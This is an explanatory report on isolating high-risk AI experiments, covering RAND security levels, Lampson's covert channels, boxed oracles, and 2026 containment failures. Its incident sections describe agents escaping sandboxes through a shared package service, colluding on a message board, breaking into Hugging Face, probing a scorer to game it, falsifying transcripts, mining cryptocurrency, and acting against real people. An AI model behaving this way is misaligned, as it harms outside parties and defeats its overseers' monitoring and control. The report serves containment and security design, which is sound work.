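# Isolated Computing for High-Risk AI Experiments

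## High-risk AI experiments and the kinds of isolation

Isolated computing means running a program on machines with few or no connections to anything else, in order to contain an accident or a theft. Governments keep classified files on such networks, and biologists handle dangerous viruses in sealed laboratories for much the same reason. AI developers need isolation even before they have a product, because a model can do damage during training or testing.

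Current AI models consist mostly of numbers called *weights*, which are set during a long computation called a *training run*. The model attempts a prediction or a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights to improve the score, repeating this many millions of times. Almost everything the developer paid for ends up in the weights, and whoever copies them has the model. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, training OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running a model of that period cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word). A thief avoids the training cost, pays only to run the model, and can use it without restrictions or monitoring.

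A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an *agent* when a developer connects it to tools, such as a command line or a browser, that carry out some of that text as commands. Developers usually run agents in a *sandbox*, an environment that software restricts so that code can run there without reaching other systems. OpenAI describes the sandbox it used for hacking tests in 2026 as isolated from both the company's internal infrastructure and the public internet.

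### What makes an experiment high-risk

A *high-risk experiment* is a training run or test whose model could do serious harm if the model or its outputs got out. The clearest example is a hacking test with the safeguards turned down, meaning the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. Testers turn them down because they want to know what the model can do, and with safeguards on, the test partly measures how often it refuses. *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber security agency, covers tests in which a model or agent has access to code execution, tools, credentials or networks, or in which testers have reduced or disabled its safeguards to find the full extent of its abilities. It does not cover everyday use of agents, which is the subject of *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*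 (2026), which the directorate co-wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

Reinforcement learning in which the model runs code is a less obvious case, since nobody sets out to test anything dangerous. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. The model writes a program, and the training system runs it, scores the result and uses the score to adjust the model's weights. This happens too often for a person to read each attempt. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, including methods the designers did not intend. Engineers call this reward hacking, and OpenAI describes it as "a common problem in training and evaluations". If the quickest way to a high score is to exploit a gap in the sandbox, training will strengthen the model's tendency to look for gaps.

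Some researchers deliberately train a harmful trait into a model. They might teach it to deceive its users, or to insert faults into code when a certain phrase appears, and then check whether the usual safety methods detect or remove the trait. These methods are hard to test without a model that is known to have the trait. Many of these experiments are harmless, such as training a small model to lie about arithmetic, but the risk grows with the model's ability.

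### Theft, action and leaked findings

The most familiar danger is that an outsider, or an employee working for one, steals the model's weights. RAND identified 38 ways to do this, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins, and found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them somewhere. Theft of an experimental model may be worse than theft of a product, because the experimental model may lack working safeguards or may have been deliberately given a harmful trait.

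A model can also cause harm by acting on systems outside the experiment, even if nobody breaks in and escape is not its goal. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, places its own incident among several that year in which agents under test did things their operators had not intended, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). OpenAI, in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, traced its most severe case to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". Safeguards that detect intruders at the perimeter are little use here, because the model starts on the inside. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) therefore classes a model that might sabotage research or copy itself out as a distinct form of insider threat.

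Findings can leak even when the weights stay secure and the model behaves. A hacking test may reveal a flaw in software that millions of people use, and a training experiment may reveal a cheap way to give a model a dangerous skill. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) studied the closest well-documented analogue, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. Unlike weights, which sit in one place on a guarded server, know-how is spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass some of it on. The experts they consulted rated obtaining it through people as highly feasible for attackers at every level of skill. The study covers valuable methods rather than dangerous test results, but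 both are small enough to leak in these ways.

### Physical, logical and contractual isolation

Logical isolation, the everyday kind, relies on software controls: sandboxes, firewall rules, accounts with narrow permissions and short-lived passwords. It is cheap, engineers can change it in minutes, and many experiments can share one set of machines. It handles the ordinary failure in which a program or a logged-in user tries to access something off limits. But flaws in its code can defeat it, and an agent in a hacking test is there to find flaws in code.

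Physical isolation still protects an experiment when software fails. The experiment runs on its own machines, perhaps in its own room or building. The strictest form is an *air gap*, in which the machines have no network connection to outside systems, so a firewall bug cannot let traffic through. At the fourth of RAND's five security levels, defenders stop trusting software assurances at critical points and build the protection into hardware. Physical isolation requires dedicated equipment and slows the work. People with access can also still carry things in or out, including information they remember.

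Contractual isolation applies to people who are authorized to get past the other barriers. If a developer rents space in a shared data centre, the operator's staff have the keys. An outside testing firm may hold credentials for an unreleased model. The developer can bind both with terms on who may enter, what they may look at, whom they must tell when something goes wrong, and what they owe if they break the agreement. These terms block nothing by themselves, and they bind only people and companies. They are also weakest where secrecy matters most, because a leak can go unnoticed. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, observed that a customer who gets bad results from a program can use them as evidence for a claim, but a customer whose data has leaked will generally have no sign of it. Enforcing a secrecy clause therefore requires a separate way to detect breaches.

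All three barriers help prevent theft, but only the logical and physical ones help contain a model that reaches outside its environment. Leaks of findings depend heavily on people, so the useful measures against them are secrecy agreements and limiting how many people know the findings. Instructing a model to stay inside its environment does not isolate it, and the Australian Signals Directorate cautions against relying solely on prompts or built-in safeguards.

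### RAND's five security levels

How strong the barriers need to be depends on who is trying to get past them. RAND therefore defines each numbered level of its scale by the attackers it should stop. Each level also includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | How the developer keeps the weights | Independent security layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Internal storage, with best-effort encryption | None specified |
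| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | On servers only, never on personal devices | None specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | On dedicated devices, behind software that makes copying harder | Two |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | In isolated storage, with hardware limits on the rate of output | Four |
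| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | On a completely isolated network, except for production use | Eight |

The definitions are hedged, especially for SL5. SL1 to SL4 each describe a system that "can likely thwart" the specified attackers, while SL5 describes one that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. RAND's interviewees largely agreed on the first two levels but disagreed sharply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024, and Thiergart and colleagues drafted their standard so that developers could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

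Also, the scale measures only how well the weights are protected from theft, copying or mimicry. A laboratory could score well on it and still fail to keep an agent off somebody else's server. Many of the same measures help with both problems, as Thiergart and colleagues argue, but their first draft contains none aimed specifically at a misbehaving model.

### Lampson's confinement problem

The theory of confining programs long predates current concern about AI. Lampson, a computer scientist then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, imagined a customer who must give private data to someone else's program in order to use it. Ordinary protection can stop the program from opening files it has no right to, but the customer also needs to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. Lampson called this the confinement problem, and he set a strict standard for solving it. A confined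 program may stop working properly, but it must be unable to leak data. High-risk AI experiments pose the same problem, with a model, or code a model writes, in place of the borrowed program.

He listed possible leaks, each subtler than the last, and sorted them into three kinds:

- *Storage channels* are places where the program can write and an outsider can later read. A file is the obvious example. A less obvious one is the lock that stops two programs from using the same file at once: the lock is either on or off, so it can carry one bit of information.
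- *Legitimate channels* exist to carry information out, and the program hides something extra in them. Lampson's example is the bill for the service, which the owner must see. A restricted format cuts the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, though not to zero.
- *Covert channels* are effects that nobody intended for communication. A program that works the machine harder at some moments than at others changes how fast everything else runs, and another program can notice. The signal is noisy, but with suitable coding a message will get through reliably, however small the effect, provided it is not zero. It may take a very long time.

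Total isolation, which forbids the confined program from calling any other program, would certainly work. Lampson rejected it as "quite impractical" because it rules out even routine requests to the operating system. He instead allowed calls to programs that are either confined themselves or trusted by the customer. The operating system can't be confined, so the customer has to trust it. Someone must then find and block every channel through it, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in a system of even moderate complexity.

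For the legitimate and covert channels he proposed *masking*, in which the customer decides what goes into them. The customer works out the bill in advance, as a company does with a purchase order. The operating system holds the program to an agreed pattern of activity, slowing it down or adding pointless disk reads where necessary. Where that uses too many resources, the operating system can instead limit how much information a channel carries, and the customer accepts the remaining leakage.

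Lecture slides from Purdue University summarise Steven Lipner's 1975 reply to Lampson as concluding that closing the storage and legitimate channels has little effect on a system's efficiency, but closing the covert channel seems to carry "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty". For a training run that occupies thousands of expensive chips, that penalty is a strong reason to settle for the cap instead of closing the covert channel.

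### The AI in a box

Philosophers came to a similar problem by asking how anyone could control a machine more intelligent than people. One old proposal is to keep it in a box, with no tools, no network and a single text channel. It would then have far fewer ways to do harm, and its operators could read everything it sent. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined the version they call an Oracle AI, which only answers questions. They concluded that an Oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous.

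The main objection to isolation is that it does not make a system's output safe. A system that lets nothing out is safe but useless, so a useful one must produce output that somebody will act on. That output could be a program with a hidden fault, advice that steers the reader toward the system's goals, or an accurate recipe for a weapon. It leaves through what Lampson calls the legitimate channel. Isolation can narrow this channel, but closing it would defeat the system's purpose.

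Limiting how fast data can leave a building can make stealing a model's weights impractical, but it barely delays the leak of a short written finding. Suppose the weights fill one terabyte, or eight trillion bits, and all routes out of the building carry a combined 100 bits per second. Copying the weights out would take about 2,500 years, while copying out a 3,000-character page of text, at eight bits per character, would take four minutes.

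Researchers have since proposed Oracles that also address the content of the answers. In one design, the system chooses its answer as if nobody would read it, which removes the incentive to manipulate the reader. Another design limits the output channel to so little information that an answer can hardly contain anything harmful.

This second idea suits experiments better than products. A hacking test can report only the number of tasks the model solved, and a number between 0 and 50 can't contain dangerous instructions. But researchers usually also want the transcript, to see how the model did it, and the transcript contains the dangerous material. Experiments are also harder to isolate than an Oracle, because an Oracle needs no tools, while an agent in a hacking test needs both tools and a target. The AI Security Institute had given its agents internet access because a real attacker would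 have it. Cutting that access makes the test safer but less informative about what the model would do if an attacker used it.

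## Containment failures in 2026 and the conditions for resuming work

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident has the fullest public record of any containment failure in an AI experiment. The tests used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to write a working attack on a software flaw. One of the two models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, though the test version had fewer safeguards. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release.

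### What OpenAI meant to keep apart

OpenAI ran each test in its own container, a walled-off space on a shared machine. Each container had a command line, a browser and a way to install software. The container was supposed to keep the agent's code away from that machine and from other runs, and separate network controls were supposed to keep the code off the public internet.

Agents need software packages, the ready-made pieces of code that most programs depend on, and these normally come from the internet. OpenAI didn't want its containers contacting public sites directly, so it ran a package service for the agents inside the research environment. This is a common and sensible arrangement, but the agents could reach the service, which could reach the internet. Many workloads also logged in to it with the same credential, so one agent could read whatever another wrote there, which made the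 service a storage channel in Lampson's sense.

OpenAI says it chose these controls to balance security and usefulness, based on how it understood the threat at the time. Some experiments needed software packages or limited browsing, and the rules varied by experiment.

### Warnings from April to July

Agents left their first stray file in the package service on April 20. The first misuse that OpenAI describes in detail came on May 8, during a training run. OpenAI had accidentally given an agent an impossible task, which was to fill in a spreadsheet using Google Drive files it could not reach. The agent tried to reach the internet through the package service, failed, and left a file behind. Four days later, an agent in another run, also missing a file, left a note in the service asking for someone to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message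 board. They could post without hacking anything because the shared credential let every agent write to the service. By May 26, agents had used the service to reach the internet, and around the same time an internal team at OpenAI noticed some of the activity.

On June 26, agents in a hacking test gained administrator control of the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using the service to exchange messages and reach other systems, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. The activity continued for another week, until its volume took the service down late on July 4.

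Responders did not find the administrator-level takeover until then. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and by July 6 were running a rebuilt version that had no shared credential and blocked the known weak points. OpenAI restarted the hacking tests on July 7. An agent reached the public internet at 00:06 UTC on July 8.

Between July 10 and July 13, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems using passwords that people had left exposed online and software flaws the agents had found themselves. They ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face server processes and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used accounts and applications belonging to other companies' customers to stage the attack.

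Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had suffered a security incident. OpenAI contacted it the next day as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI found the answer only after a July 19 alert that agents were attacking its own research systems. While investigating the alert, responders found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored. They contacted Hugging Face on July 20, and OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on July 21.

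The victim noticed before the laboratory did, and the laboratory found out through different misbehaviour. By then, 11 days had passed since the agents reached the internet, and 22 since the on-call staff let the June run continue. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says that the leaders responsible for detection and response did not understand in early July how significant the message board was.

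The restart on July 7 was arguably the worst mistake. On-call staff made the June decision in the middle of a run, but by July 6 OpenAI knew that agents had taken over the package service. It repaired the weaknesses it had found but left the agents connected to a service that was connected to the internet, so the next unknown flaw in that service was enough to let them out again.

### What the agents were after

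OpenAI's investigation suggests that the tests were part of the cause. Models had tried the 898 ExploitGym tasks many times without solving 198 of them, and some of those 198 may be impossible. They make up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI gave them more time to work. An agent with an unsolvable task, plenty of time and training that rewards persistence will try many approaches, including some that are prohibited.

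Training had made this worse, because the message board and the unintended internet access were available during the weeks when the research model was learning, and it was sometimes rewarded for getting round its restrictions. OpenAI later found that, in one of the runs that produced the model, agents probed their surroundings more often as training went on. A leaky training environment is therefore dangerous even if nothing gets out of it, because the model can carry the habit of probing into its next environment.

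OpenAI also allowed an outside assessment, which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. They worked unpaid on OpenAI's premises for six days, with access to more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the July message board, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Over 90% of the agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in.

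The two accounts differ on the agents' goal. OpenAI describes agents searching for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. This matters for designing safer tests, because hiding the answers would not have removed the agents' reason to study the scorer.

Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, while OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if the monitors read a record separate from those transcripts, but an investigator would want to know which record they had been given.

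The assessment checks only part of OpenAI's account. OpenAI asked for it to cover July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so it did not examine the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information, although the three investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the text. The account of the missed warnings in May and June therefore comes largely from OpenAI itself, though it is unflattering to the company, which is some reason to believe it.

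### Incidents at Alibaba, the AI Security Institute and OpenAI again

Researchers at the Chinese technology company Alibaba described an earlier case in a December 2025 technical report on an agent model called ROME. They were training ROME by reinforcement learning on cloud servers when the cloud provider's firewall, which was not part of the experiment, flagged suspicious traffic from those servers, some of it typical of cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected an outside intruder or a configuration mistake. But the alerts recurred over several runs, and their timing matched episodes in the training records in which the model was using tools and running code, though nobody had asked it to mine anything.

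The AI Security Institute had deliberately given its agents internet access, so its July 2026 incident did not involve an escape. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access against real targets, in what the institute describes as "sustained action against real people beyond the remit of their task". Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions, including attempts to set up fake identities online and to plant harmful code in an open-source project. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for most of this behaviour, and GPT-5.6 Sol was involved in two of the actions. Axios adds that Anthropic and Meta had separately reported similar sandbox escapes in their internal testing.

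OpenAI's next failure came on September 20, after it had tightened its rules. *What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026) recounts the company's incident report. A research model in training was working in a sandbox that was supposed to have no live internet access. Its task was to identify the author of a blog post from a set of clues. Its search tool returned irrelevant material, and the sandbox blocked the large search engines. The model found that one network service was still reachable and used it to question a public chatbot. Fourteen of the questions contained clues about the author. The answers were mostly useless, and the model never identified anyone.

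Monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person was reviewing it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't. Staff were unsure whether it should have been stopped, and someone ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI's review of the logs also found other internet requests that the monitor had rated as less serious than they were. In some cases the monitor had classed a useless reply as a failed connection, although any reply meant that the model had reached the internet. Another detector was meant to catch this kind of traffic, but it was set to ignore the environment where the run took place.

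| Incident | Intended boundary | Kind of weakness | Who noticed, and how quickly | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's ROME, reported December 2025 | A sandbox for code that the model ran in training | A usable connection to outside systems | The cloud provider's firewall; the team found the cause after alerts in several runs | Unauthorised connections, and computing power diverted to cryptocurrency mining |
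| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | No internet, and no contact between runs | A shared package service with unknown flaws, and before July a shared credential | Hugging Face first; OpenAI 11 days after agents reached the internet | Break-in at Hugging Face, misuse of other companies' customer accounts, damage to OpenAI's own systems |
| AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Internet access for the assigned task only | Loose limits on what agents could do online | The institute, which reported it in August and added real-time monitoring afterwards | 19 unsanctioned actions, some against real people |
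| OpenAI, September 2026 | No live internet | A network service left reachable by mistake | OpenAI's monitoring, in 15 minutes; the run stopped about two and a half hours later | Some task material reached a public chatbot |

The agents varied widely in skill, and the July agents were highly capable, but all four incidents began with a connection that the operator had provided on purpose or left open by accident. The table also suggests that OpenAI got much better at noticing incidents between July and September, though it was not yet good at stopping them.

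### What had to change before work resumed

Right after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which experiments could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. OpenAI announced these measures on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety.

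The Hugging Face incident was only one reason for OpenAI's pause. On August 7, OpenAI had also concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's risk policy. Fortune reports that this policy already committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level. The pause is therefore weak evidence of what a laboratory would do after a containment failure alone.

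OpenAI says it has designed its network controls so that one compromised experiment or supporting service cannot, by itself, open access to the internet or to other internal networks. This is the most important new condition. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two barriers has a one-in-a-hundred chance of failing during a run. If the failures are unrelated, both barriers will fail together about once in ten thousand runs. If both depend on the same package service, the chance stays close to one in a hundred, no matter how many barriers are added that also depend on it. OpenAI therefore put untrusted code inside virtual machines, which imitate a separate computer and are harder to break out of than containers. It also placed one set of network controls around the sandbox and another around the whole cluster, and removed the package service from the research sandboxes.

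The September incident got past this rule without an attack. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters story in The Jakarta Post, traces the access to a configuration error. A rule against single points of failure has to cover mistakes as well as attacks, on every route out. In August, OpenAI had only "started implementing" its new requirements.

The second pause was wider, covering all training, testing and other use of OpenAI's most capable models that involved tools. The company committed to verifying that it had closed the gap and to attacking its own defences further before it began a new training run. It also put two independent blocks on the route the model had used, and abandoned further training of that model. The model's training had already penalised this behaviour, but evidently not enough. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced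 security, no internet access* reported that OpenAI announced on October 23 that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, with internet access barred during their training.

During that pause, on September 28, OpenAI set out guidelines for what it calls safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead; aviation and nuclear power use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, and treats a full safety case as something to work towards. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn published a detailed summary by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. It describes these requirements:

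- The argument must cover the model's training, its containment and live monitoring.
- Another member of the team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer it.
- Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
- If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.
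- If a new problem undermines the argument, such as a newly found security flaw, OpenAI must be ready to pause every affected run immediately.
- Records of what agents did must be kept in a form that nobody can alter.
- After a serious incident, OpenAI investigates the cause, tells affected outsiders as soon as possible and publishes its findings.

Several of these conditions address known failures fairly directly. A deadline for responding to alerts would help when staff don't respond, and a duty to pause affected runs would have made it harder to restart on July 7 with the package service still in place. The deadline would not have helped on September 20, when a person responded within minutes but the run continued. The assumptions behind that run, which Zinner quotes, were that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch it if it did. The published summary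 of those assumptions included nothing about what would happen after monitoring caught it.

Everyone who holds the veto works for OpenAI. 卜 notes that internal oversight bodies also get access to the documents, but a company under competitive pressure still judges its own readiness. Zinner argues that the open question is whether outside auditors get to examine the evidence before the laboratory decides. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, is more relaxed. In an interview that Zinner cites, he treats containment failures as ordinary engineering problems, to be handled by finding the cause, fixing it and improving the process. He would also welcome outside auditors. The July restart is some evidence against his view, because OpenAI had found a cause and fixed it.

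The AI Security Institute restarted in phases. It paused its highest-risk hacking tests and committed to tightening controls on internet access, monitoring tests live, and reviewing how it designs tests and their environments before resuming them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped with the work. On October 1 the institute said it had made all three changes and could resume most of its evaluations, with more security work to follow. OpenAI's network rules have no real equivalent to the design review. The ExploitGym figures suggest that they should, because an agent with a solvable task has less reason to look elsewhere for a solution.

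### What the pauses cost

OpenAI says that meeting the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it has not given a figure. The known setbacks are two lost weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, a large run on hold, a second stoppage that began in September, and one model whose training OpenAI abandoned. Monitoring also uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the model being monitored. In mid-August, many experiments involving Astra were still waiting to move to the new environment, and OpenAI was moving safety research first. That order makes sense, but it also means the pause had been delaying safety research.

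Pausing also brings a competitive disadvantage, since rivals did not stop. OpenAI makes this point in a proposal for shared industry rules, according to an AI-assisted news summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The company has an interest in saying so, because shared rules would bind its competitors too. Still, a laboratory that expects to fall behind by pausing will be tempted to describe a failure as minor. The on-call staff did the same in June, though probably for reasons unrelated to competition.

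The AI Security Institute exists to find out what new models can do. While its most dangerous tests were on hold, it mainly lost information, because companies kept developing new models.

Costs could rise much further. Huang said in an interview that he would not be surprised if proper testing multiplied the computing power needed to develop a model by ten. His company, Nvidia, sells that computing power, which is a reason to discount his estimate somewhat.

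### Whether the failures call for air gaps

After the Hugging Face hack, some security experts concluded that frontier AI tests should be air-gapped, or physically disconnected from outside networks. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) quotes Harpreet Sidhu, Accenture's cybersecurity lead, as saying that air-gapping "kind of isn't optional anymore". Andrew Scott of the security company Todyl said that developers should "definitely" consider it. Both spoke in July, about four weeks before OpenAI published its technical report, so they knew the outcome but not the detailed causes.

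Engineers can fix those causes in software, without an air gap. They can replace a shared credential with separate ones, load approved packages in advance instead of using a package service that connects the inside to the outside, and block everything that an experiment has no stated need for, so that a forgotten network service doesn't stay open. At the AI Security Institute, disconnecting the agents would have changed the test.

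An air gap would also have prevented only part of the July incident. Agents on a disconnected network can still leave messages for each other through a shared service, and they can still take over the machines around them, as they did at OpenAI on July 19. An air gap would have protected Hugging Face, but the separation between runs would have failed in the same way.

The better argument for air gaps is that people make mistakes. OpenAI's engineers repaired the package service in early July knowing that agents had just taken it over, and the repair held for about two days. In September, with stricter rules and the whole company on alert, someone still left a route open. On a network with no outside connection, mistakes like these don't give agents access to the internet. Software isolation can in principle prevent that access too, but only if every setting stays correct throughout a long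 training run while engineers keep changing the environment.

OpenAI has moved part of the way toward isolation. It now trains its frontier models in offline environments, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The automatic stop is prudent, but it implies that OpenAI does not consider escape physically impossible. When the company had its strongest models attack the rebuilt environment, they still found ways out of the hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

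## Dedicated hardware and secured buildings

A developer that does not want to rely on software barriers such as virtual machines can isolate experiments with walls, locked doors and chips that run only approved code. The fullest public plan for this is the SL5 draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues. Version 0.1, from March 2026, appears to be the only version so far.

The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that worked with about 100 engineers and security specialists from AI developers, government and data-centre companies. The group assumed an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts with several years and up to $1 billion to spend. The draft lists additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, and covers only measures that take years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff. A developer that followed all of it would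 still need most of the ordinary controls for high-security systems.

### From the fence to the machine room

Thiergart and colleagues divide a site by its network connections. Every machine with a network path to protected information must be in a *Red Zone*. A *Black Zone* has no such path. The same building can contain both, and one company's Red Zones can be in different cities.

Protected information includes the developer's secrets and the weights of its *covered models*, models that pass a capability threshold the developer sets. A small model that researchers train to deceive people may fall below the threshold, in which case the draft would not require any special protection for it, even though the experiment is high-risk.

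An intruder would first have to get past ordinary layers of security, such as a perimeter fence, checks at the building's entrance and a controlled area around the Red Zone. These layers are mainly meant to give guards more chances to notice someone early.

The Red Zone follows ICD 705, the US intelligence agencies' rules for rooms where people handle highly sensitive secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous barrier, with enough sound insulation to prevent eavesdropping. The draft bans windows except where safety codes require them, and those must not open. Pipes, air ducts and power cables must not leave gaps where they pass through the barrier. Shielding blocks radio emissions, and motion sensors cover the inside. When an alarm sounds, guards have five minutes to respond if secret material is accessible in the room, or 15 if staff have locked it in approved containers.

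Red Zones also have no wireless devices, cameras, microphones or video calls, and technicians must remove or disable the wireless parts of any equipment. This mainly defends against spies, but it also helps with containment, because an agent that takes over a machine can't switch on a radio that technicians have removed.

Government officials normally accredit rooms like these, but under the draft, the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager does. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

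### Entry, the two-person rule and vetting

People enter a Red Zone through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors, where sensors check that nobody has slipped in behind someone else. Only staff with the highest of five clearance levels may be inside without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including visiting technicians and staff with the second-highest clearance, needs a continuous escort and a log of what they do.

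A similar rule applies to commands. Two people, at least one with the top clearance, must approve sensitive operations on the weights. The developer can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key between them so that neither part works alone. A spy would then have to recruit two people. The rule offers less protection against mistakes, because two colleagues under the same deadline can easily agree on a bad decision.

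The entry rule could be very expensive. Researchers can use the SL5 network only from inside a Red Zone, so the draft, read literally, requires each of them to have the top clearance or a full-time escort. That would be hard for a company with hundreds of researchers, and it fits badly with the draft's aim of allowing quick experiments on most of the network.

All five clearance levels begin with a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances. For the top two levels, the company also interviews the employee and people who know them. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Employment terms also get stricter at higher levels, starting with a standard secrecy agreement, then adding duties to report foreign contacts and travel, and finally limiting what employees may do after they leave.

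But companies can investigate only what the law allows. Most technology companies use commercial background checks, which typically cover criminal records and past employment. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, point out that these checks cannot show whether someone's finances expose them to blackmail or whether they have troubling contacts with a foreign intelligence service. Government investigators can look into both, and lying to them can be a crime. Thiergart and colleagues accept that private vetting is inherently limited and leave open whether it can ever be good enough for SL5. They also question whether strict privacy laws in places such as California and Illinois would let companies monitor staff as closely as planned.

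In *Security*, a talk, Thiergart (2025) argued that government clearances take too long for the AI industry and that many of the technical staff at American AI companies are not US citizens. She also said that dividing knowledge into sealed compartments, as secret government programmes do, would reduce productivity too much. Gekker and colleagues mention a compromise in which investigators run selected parts of the clearance process, such as a check for ties to foreign intelligence, without issuing a clearance. This seems the most practical option, though a useful check of that kind would probably still depend on government records.

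### Weight enclaves and the wider network

The whole SL5 network is air-gapped from the outside world. It contains *weight enclaves*, smaller networks with extra isolation. These hold the weights of covered models and only the machines that need direct access to them, such as those that train the models, run them or study their internals. Each enclave is in a single building and has no direct network link to any other enclave, and its hardware limits how fast data can leave. Everything else, including less risky models, runs on the wider network, which can connect several sites over encrypted links.

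Under the single-building rule, developers who want to spread one training run over several data centres have to carry any data transfer too large for the cap between buildings on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make such training infeasible.

Enclaves also have stricter rules about code than the wider network. A program can run in an enclave only after the developer has tested it and signed it cryptographically, and nobody may write code there and run it on the spot. The wider network allows code that has not been through full human review, because applying the enclave rules everywhere would slow research greatly.

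Experiments that AI models write and run therefore take place outside the enclaves. Suppose a covered model is testing an idea for a better training method:

1. Signed software in the enclave runs the model, which produces text containing a program.
2. The program leaves the enclave and runs on a confined machine in the wider network. This can be a separate physical computer or a virtual one, and it has few privileges.
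3. The results go back into the enclave, where the model reads them and writes its next program.

A hacking test of a covered model would presumably work the same way, with the model inside the enclave and both the attack code and its target outside. This is a sensible defence against theft, since code that a model has just written should not run next to the weights. But it means that the strictest barrier in the draft protects the weights without protecting the outside world from the experiment.

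The confined machine and the outer air gap are the only two barriers containing the experiment. Code that breaks out of the confined machine reaches a network that also holds other experiments and the company's research. The draft describes the enclaves in detail but gives few details about the confined machines beyond their limited privileges. For a hacking test, a separate physical computer is a better choice than a virtual machine, because OpenAI's models have already broken out of hardened virtual machines.

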